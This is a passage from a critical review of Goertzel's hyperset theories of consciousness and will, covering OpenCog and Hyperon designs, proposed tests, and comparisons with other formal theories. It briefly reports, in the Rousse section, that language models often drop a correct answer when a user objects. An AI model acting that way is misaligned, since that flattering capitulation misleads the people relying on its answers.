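This is right only to a small extent. A standard result about program lengths is that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. An observer's preference for loops can therefore decide between descriptions of nearly equal length, but its effect does not keep growing as the nesting gets deeper.

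The defence also implies that two observers could disagree about whether Ben is conscious of the tree and both be right. Ben is supposed to be reflectively conscious because his mind contains a certain hyperset, and on this defence, whether it does depends on the observer. This would be harmless if hypersets were only a convenient way to describe minds, as Goertzel's 2008 comparison with differential equations suggests, but it is much harder to accept if the hyperset is supposed to be what distinguishes Ben from a worm.

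Goertzel could make Ben the observer. *The Hidden Pattern* has a version of the intensity formula that measures complexity relative to background knowledge, and that background could be everything Ben knows. Loops would then have low complexity if Ben's brain already represented them, but somebody would have to find out whether it does.

### The route through OpenCog

Goertzel thinks that digital computers can probably be as conscious as people. His one reservation is that physics might prevent an ordinary digital computer from ever becoming intelligent enough, because signals take time to cross a large machine and very small components obey quantum rules. He considers this extremely unlikely and says that a quantum computer would probably work in that case.

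Goertzel's own design, CogPrime, keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links that he calls Atoms. Each Atom has a short-term and a long-term importance value. Importance spreads through the network according to equations borrowed from economics, and at any moment a small set of Atoms, called the attentional focus, is much more important than the rest.

Atoms that repeatedly become important together form a map. Goertzel argues that focused attention creates maps as a by-product of careful reasoning. To reason accurately about a group of items, the system should learn how each combination behaves. Ten items have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so the focus can hold only a few items, perhaps fewer than ten. As the system tries the combinations, it finds items that are useful together and adds links between them, which turns the group into a map.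 One item can also stand for a whole map, which allows maps of maps.

The most important map would be the self-map, the network that the system uses to predict, explain and simulate its own behaviour. In 2011, OpenCog controlled virtual dogs that learned behaviours by imitation and reward and responded to simple questions. Suppose one of these dogs learned to predict when it would fetch a ball and when it would wander off. The Atoms behind these predictions would be the start of a self-map. CogPrime could then create a Self Node as the map's hub. If the dog found it useful to suppose that it causes its owner's praise, it would add a CausalImplicationLink from the Self Node to the praise. Goertzel expects such links to correlate with the feeling of willing.

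The new link is about the dog, so it becomes part of the self-map. The dog can then represent itself as something that regards itself as a cause, and so on for several levels. Goertzel says that the hyperset for will approximates this finite recursion. But his design seems to allow a more direct loop in the Atomspace, formed by a Self Node that stands for a map and also belongs to it. Nobody would need to infer this loop from a series of iterates. Whether it had anything to do with will would depend on what the dog did with it.

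By 2011, Goertzel and his colleagues had seen simple maps form, but no self-map. They had run some causal inference, but not together with self-modelling. Goertzel expected a self-map to appear once a virtual agent had rich enough experience, including varied interactions with other agents.

He also describes a more ambitious possibility, which nobody had implemented. Programmers could build hypersets into Combo, the simple language CogPrime uses to represent its procedures. The system could then look for self-referential patterns in its own Atomspace and reason about them, which might strengthen them and make them easier to find again. Since most of CogPrime's knowledge is uncertain, the hypersets would need probabilities too, and Goertzel proposes infinite-order probabilities. A first-order probability might be a coin's chance of landing heads, and a second-order probability would be the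 chance that the first figure is correct. An infinite-order probability continues this series without end.

According to Goertzel, these probabilities reduce to simple matrix calculations, and the system could use them to compare how well two self-referential structures fit its data. But he says the probabilities are only partially ordered, so some pairs cannot be ranked and the comparison would not always give an answer. He admits that the scheme goes well beyond what a brain could plausibly do in detail, though he thinks brains might do something roughly similar by encoding whole neural networks as inputs to other networks.

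### What the later work keeps

Hypersets remain in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, which reprints the 2011 diagrams for consciousness and will. It connects them to a logic that tolerates contradictions and counts the evidence for and against a statement separately. It also has a newer measure of pattern, in which the cost of a pair is the complexity of its two parts plus the cost of combining them:

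intensity = (c(E) − cost of the pair) / c(E)

If the 300 bits in the earlier example included the bits needed for combining, the pair would again score 0.85. This formula has no distance term, which removes the problem with distances in bits but also removes any allowance for noise. The problem with idle hypersets gets worse because, under the newer definition, something is a subpattern if it forms a pattern together with anything at all. One program that ignores Ω is therefore enough to make Ω a subpattern.

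*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a ground-up redesign of OpenCog that keeps the same core theories of cognition. It refers readers to Goertzel's 2021 overview for a fuller treatment of those theories, so the hyperset models are still part of Hyperon's intellectual background, but this does not mean that the software uses them.

Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, is better suited to self-reference than Combo was. Goertzel (2021), in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, treats a MeTTa program as a set of rules that find pieces of the Atomspace and replace them with others. The Atomspace can store these rules in the same form as any other knowledge, so a program can inspect and rewrite programs, including itself. He also considers programs that compare the execution traces (step-by-step records) of other programs,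 programs that compare those comparisons, and so on, and he studies the limit of this process mathematically. The resulting hierarchy looks much like the iterates of 2011, but it is built from comparisons between programs rather than from awareness.

Warrell, Potapov and colleagues (2022), including Goertzel, build counterparts of hypersets into a formal model of MeTTa in a paper on probabilistic programming. In one example, they describe the same network both by a finite expression and by an equation in which the network appears on both sides. This answers the worry about finite machines, since a computer can work with the equation without unrolling it. But they aim to let an AI learn new ways of reasoning as well as new facts, which a system could do without being conscious.

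### Testing the models

Goertzel proposed two kinds of test in 2011, one on brain data and one on the execution traces of AI systems. In the first, a person reports being reflectively conscious of an apple, and researchers check whether the corresponding hyperset is a subpattern in the person's brain activity. He acknowledged that nobody could yet analyse brain data this way, but thought it was within the reach of science.

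Goertzel does not say what result would count against him, and as the rock photograph shows, finding the hyperset to some degree would not support his claim. A useful experiment would need a comparison, such as the same person looking at the apple without reflecting on it. The looped description would have to beat a finite rule only when the person was reflecting. Researchers would also have to restrict their search to a limited class of programs because, as *The Hidden Pattern* admits, finding the best patterns is uncomputable in general.

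Execution traces are easier to work with because they can be complete. They would be most informative for a system whose programmers had not built hypersets into its language, since finding hypersets in Combo after building them into it would be unsurprising.

It is not clear whether anyone has run either test. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* does report that Goertzel and his colleagues measured Phi, a score for how strongly a system integrates information, in an OpenCog system that controlled a humanoid robot. But a system can integrate information without representing itself, so a high score would not support the hyperset models.

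Experiments on language models are more directly relevant. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to attend to their own attending, with prompts such as "focus on focus". It also cites Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, which reports that when two copies of the same model talked without a set topic, they began to describe their own conscious experiences. The word "consciousness" came up in every trial.

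Neither of these tested Goertzel's model. They are relevant to the materialist version of his test, which starts from systems that report experiences. But a model trained on a lot of human writing about consciousness could produce such reports without any nested self-representation. To find out whether it has one, researchers would have to record the model's internal activity while it wrote the report, and see whether a loop described that activity better than a rule that stopped after two or three levels.

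## How the models compare with other formal theories

When Goertzel searched for earlier hyperset theories of consciousness, he found Andreas Lisewski's *The concept of strong and weak virtual reality* but missed Miranker and Zuckerman's *Mathematical Foundations of Consciousness* (2008), which builds a theory of consciousness on AFA. His definitions of consciousness and will still came before their theory, since he blogged them in February 2008 and their manuscript is dated 15 May. Their work was also easy to miss because they say they prefer never to use the word "hyper-set".

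### Earlier theories built on hypersets

Lisewski starts from two kinds of self-awareness distinguished by the theorist Sommerhoff. First-order self-awareness is a representation of the world and oneself in it. Second-order self-awareness is a representation of the fact that one is having a first-order representation. Lisewski models each representation as a set. He assumes that ordinary sets are enough to model everyday experience, because no physical object is a proper part of itself. He speculates that virtual reality might one day give people experiences that only hypersets can model. His example is M. C. Escher's staircase, on which one can walk down four flights and end up at the starting point.

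The hypersets in this theory describe strange things someone might experience, and self-awareness doesn't depend on them. If the set E represents seeing a tree, then a set with E as a member, such as {E}, can represent the awareness of seeing it, and {E} has no loop unless E has one. Awareness of being aware of something therefore takes only two levels, and Goertzel would need a further reason to think it takes a loop.

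Miranker and Zuckerman give self-containing sets a much larger role. They model an experience as a set x. A "consciousness operator" K acts on x to produce a set Kx, which models the awareness of that experience. Every such operator must obey four axioms:

- Kx is a subset of x, so awareness contains only what was in the experience.
- x is not a member of Kx.
- Kx is not a member of x.
- If x is a subset of y, then Kx consists of the members of x that are also in Ky, so awareness of part of an experience agrees with awareness of the whole.

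Their main example is the Russell operator, which keeps only the members of a set that do not contain themselves. It turns {∅, Ω} into {∅}.

Under these axioms, awareness is never a member of itself. If Kx were a member of Kx, it would also be a member of x, which the axioms forbid. The axioms are compatible with Goertzel's theory because they exclude from awareness only sets that are direct members of themselves. His R is an ordered list that contains itself a few levels down but is not one of its own members, so the Russell operator would keep it.

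The axioms have the odd consequence that a person must be aware of every part of any experience without loops. Since awareness of a part must agree with awareness of the whole, an operator that discards an item from one experience discards it from all of them. Suppose that an operator keeps every member of some ordinary set y (one without loops) but discards y itself. When applied to an experience that consists of y and all its members, the operator keeps only the members, so the resulting awareness is the set y. This is a contradiction, because y is a member of the experience and awareness of an experience cannot be a member of it. An operator that keeps all the members of an ordinary set must therefore keep the set too. Since ∅ has no members, every operator must keep it, and the same reasoning then extends to all other ordinary sets.

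For hypersets, the axioms do not determine whether the subject is aware of anything. The Russell operator satisfies them, and so does another operator that Miranker and Zuckerman give, which also discards any set that has Ω as a member. If an experience contains only the set {∅, Ω}, the Russell operator keeps that set, while the other operator discards it and leaves the subject aware of nothing.

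They are more specific than Goertzel about how the sets relate to a brain. They treat neurons as dots and the connections between them as arrows, which gives a graph full of loops. AFA alone would make this graph useless. If every neuron connects to at least one neuron, labelling every dot Ω satisfies the rule, and AFA allows only one labelling. So they add to each neuron's set a tally, H, of the strengths of its active incoming connections:

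d(a) = {d(b) : a → b} ∪ H(a)

As with Goertzel's definitions, the loops don't distinguish anything until someone adds labels. Miranker and Zuckerman then assume that each neuron's set encodes a preconscious experience, on which a consciousness operator can act. They place these sets in a virtual, Platonic realm, whereas Goertzel wants his hypersets to be patterns in the brain.

### A machine that contains its own state

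Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *Towards a Computable & Harnessable Model of Consciousness*, build self-containment into a computer. They start from an abstract machine that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky described in 1958. Its state is a network of nodes, each of which holds a statement or a rule of inference. At each step the machine reads only the nodes near a focal node and replaces that patch of the network with another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also let a node hold a whole state, including the one it belongs to. The machine believes the statements in its current patch and in the patches of any states inside its own.

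They call a model of consciousness "harnessable" if the systems it rates as more conscious are generally more useful, and they propose four conditions for this. A conscious system should distinguish first-person beliefs from other beliefs. It should believe an unlimited series of statements such as "I see a flower" and "I see that I see a flower". It should act in non-trivial ways over long periods, and it should be able to form beliefs about other agents. They give examples for the first two conditions but do not demonstrate beliefs about other agents, and they leave open whether their machine could meet the third condition.

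Goertzel's Definition 4 doesn't produce the series about the flower, which is the old cliché about consciousness of consciousness. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, the machine's state contains the statement "x sees φ", where x and φ are both that state. Unrolling it gives the whole series. However, they wrote this state themselves and did not show a machine arriving at it after seeing a flower.

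To run the examples, they modified ShadowProver, an automated reasoning program, so that an object could hold a reference to itself. A record that points to itself is a graph with a loop, and under the anti-foundation axiom (AFA) such a graph represents a hyperset exactly, so they are too modest in calling this an approximation to true self-containment.

Their condition about first-person belief exposes a gap in Goertzel's definitions. They contrast "the second tallest person sees a flower" and "that person on the right sees a flower" with "I myself see a flower". Someone could believe either of the first two without realising that he was the person in question. Suppose that Ben has hit his head and forgotten his name, and that he reads Goertzel's definition applied to a patient called Ben and believes it. He then believes the circular statement about Ben's consciousness of the money tree,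 which is all that the most workable version of Definition 4 requires. But he doesn't know that he is Ben, and might wonder what it is like to have a money tree in one's mind.

The definitions of will and self have the same gap, since S is only a name in all three. The gap is most serious for the definition of self, because a phenomenal self that its owner might mistake for someone else's is hardly a self. Goertzel could borrow the machine's design and let S be a state that contains R, so that the loop passes through the subject as well as the statement. Even that would not be enough, because a folder on a laptop can contain a shortcut to itself without having any first-person beliefs. A belief seems to be first-person because of its effect on action. A robot that learns "my battery is low" goes to its charger, whereas a robot that learns "robot 7's battery is low" must first find out whether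 it is robot 7.

### One program under several theories

Most formal theories of consciousness do not use hypersets, and a simple case shows how much they differ from Goertzel's. A program could point a camera at a ball and store a description of its own attention, five levels deep. The description records that the program is attending to the ball, that it has registered this fact, that it has registered having registered it, and so on. No other part of the program reads the description. On Goertzel's account, these levels are five iterates of a circular structure, so the program approximates reflective consciousness to some degree, if attention is close enough to consciousness. A sixth level would improve the approximation.

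Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed, instead holds that a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Many specialised processes compete for a small shared workspace, and the winning content goes out to all the other processes. The AI researcher Stan Franklin and his colleagues built the theory into a design called LIDA, which repeats this cycle of competition and broadcast about ten times a second. The program's description is not conscious under this theory, because nothing receives it. If the program broadcast the description to its memory and its camera controls, the description would be a candidate for consciousness, but so would a description with only one level.

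The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory assigns a system a score, Φ, which roughly measures how much information its parts generate together beyond what they generate separately. Φ depends on how the parts affect one another, not on what any stored description is about, so five levels of self-description do not in themselves raise it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that some simple mathematical constructions would have a very high Φ. In his 2014 review, *Characterizing Human-Like Consciousness*, Goertzel says Tononi replied that Φ was only meant for organisms engaged with the world. Goertzel complains that Φ is then not a rigorous measure, because nobody has formally specified which systems it covers. In fact, Tononi accepted that a large grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. This keeps the theory rigorous, but many people find the conclusion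 absurd. Goertzel can't easily object to it, since his own definition of a subpattern implies that a photograph of a rock contains a trace of Ben's reflective consciousness.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's self-model theory is closer to Goertzel's account of the self. A self-model is an ongoing process by which part of a system tracks and predicts the whole, and the phenomenal self-model is its conscious part. To be conscious, the model must be available for introspection and for flexible control of action, and must fit into the system's wider picture of itself, the world and the present time. The program's description doesn't meet these conditions because the program does nothing with it. Metzinger also distinguishes systems that use an internal image of their body to guide action from systems in which that image becomes conscious, and adding levels to the description would not make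 the program either kind.

*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, discusses the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. According to this theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of where its limbs are, and conscious experience depends on what this model contains. The brain uses the model to predict and control attention. Even a crude model would qualify if it served this purpose, but five accurate levels would not if they controlled nothing. Goertzel's is the only one of these theories on which the fifth level counts in the program's favor, and it is hard to see why that level should matter if it changes nothing the program does.

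Normandale and colleagues also propose a better kind of test than Goertzel's. Researchers would look inside an AI model for a variable that seems to represent the model's own attention, and then alter that variable. If both the model's priorities and its reports about itself changed in predictable ways, the reports would probably reflect something real inside the model. Goertzel's tests only look for a structure, and would find it in the program even though scrambling the third level of the program's description would not change how the camera follows the ball. Normandale and colleagues do not claim that modelling one's own attention is sufficient for subjective experience.

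### One factor among six

By 2014, Goertzel had given self-modelling a smaller place in his theory. Goertzel's review proposes that when a human-like system is conscious of something, such as the money tree, six things should be true:

- The tree corresponds to a pattern of activity across part of the system.
- The system devotes a lot of its energy to the tree.
- It also devotes a lot of its information processing to the tree.
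- It broadcasts the tree as global workspace theory describes.
- The information associated with the tree is highly integrated.
- The tree is associated with the system's model of itself.

Goertzel would score each factor and add up the scores, with weights that depend on the system's state of consciousness, such as ordinary waking or dreaming. In OpenCog, he roughly equates the global workspace with the attentional focus.

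Only the association with a self-model comes from the hyperset paper, and it no longer involves a loop. Goertzel was now describing human-like consciousness as a whole and not just its reflective part, so he was not retracting the earlier definitions, which he repeats in the review. The change helps with the case of the climber who forgets herself on the rock face. Goertzel says the self-model matters less in a state of flow, so she can be vividly conscious of the next hold without thinking about herself. The camera program would get some credit for its self-description but little for anything else, which seems about right.

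However, Goertzel left the exact formulas to later papers, and both of his suggestions for scoring a whole system have problems. The first is to add up the system's degree of conscious access to everything in it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had argued that Tononi's measure would probably make the United States more conscious than any human being, and a sum is open to the same objection, since enough faint contents would score higher than one vivid mind. The second is to take the average, which removes the advantage of size, but a woman would then count as less conscious after memorising a telephone directory that she never thought about.

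### Answering for one's thoughts

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) draws on Kant and more recent philosophers to argue that reflective self-consciousness consists in making up one's own mind and answering for the result, and that no amount of self-monitoring adds up to it. Someone who wonders whether she believes a food truck is closed normally looks at the truck rather than examining her own mind. If she judges that it is closed, she commits herself to a claim about the world, which she ought to withdraw if the window opens again. By contrast, a man who discovers his implicit bias by watching his own behavior learns a fact about himself, but the bias is not a belief he endorses.

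Rousse suggests that an artificial system would need to keep track of its commitments, notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence, care about getting them right, and revise them because it has been wrong. The camera program does none of this. Rousse thinks current language models also fall short, partly because they often abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects. Better training might change this behavior, but Rousse would still ask whether a model that kept its answer was defending a commitment or just producing a suitable reply.

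This view raises a problem for Definition 4. A commitment must be able to turn out wrong, but if R amounts to the truth-teller, no fact could show it to be wrong. The version that requires Ben only to hold R avoids this problem by leaving truth out, so there is nothing Ben can be held accountable for.

It also suggests a counterexample to Definition 5. Imagine a shy man who thinks, "This very thought is going to make me blush", and then blushes, as he usually does. His thought has the form of Goertzel's W. It refers to itself and, by Goertzel's test, causally implies the blush, since blushes often follow such thoughts and there is a plausible mechanism. But he does not will himself to blush, and would stop if he could. Rousse distinguishes predicting one's own behaviour, as in "I'm going to lose my temper", from deciding what to do. The shy man is making a prediction, but Definition 5 does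 not distinguish it from a decision.

Rousse and Goertzel also draw the boundary of reflective consciousness in different places. Rousse says that a cat that expects a meal whenever it hears someone opening a tin lacks reflective self-consciousness, and a pigeon presumably lacks it too. The absorbed climber has it, because Rousse requires only a capacity, and the climber could defend her choice of hold if someone asked. This at least gives Rousse a single standard for both cases, which Goertzel lacks. But the disagreement is partly about what the term means, since Goertzel is looking for something that people share with pigeons, and Rousse is looking for something that makes people accountable.

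Rousse and Goertzel disagree more deeply about experience. Rousse takes seriously the possibility that a machine could have the capacities for reflection without any experience. Goertzel's panpsychism rules this out, because on that view everything has some experience.

### The paper's reception

Goertzel's paper seems to have had little influence on other formal work on consciousness. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not mention it in their review of earlier models based on self-containing objects, although they too wanted a self-containing structure that a computer could use, and Goertzel had already described how his hypersets might arise in a working AI framework. They discuss Miranker and Zuckerman's model and a 2014 model by Paul Corazza, who used such objects to represent the Vedic doctrine that only pure consciousness exists. They find neither model easy to compute with.

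Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, introduces the field with examples from neuroscience, philosophy, physics, mathematics and psychology. Goertzel's models are not among them, but Kleiner's main complaint about existing models applies to them too. Some aspects of experience are private or impossible to put into words, so no reasonable method could establish whether two people share them. Kleiner argues that a mathematical model should allow for this, and that almost none do. If two people had the same hyperset for seeing a ripe tomato, but one experienced red and the other green, Goertzel's definitions would not distinguish their experiences. Goertzel could reply that he had set the hard problem aside and was only describing structure.

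These omissions suggest that most people in the field either did not know about the models or did not need them. They do not show that anyone considered the models and rejected them, and other researchers may have discussed the models elsewhere.
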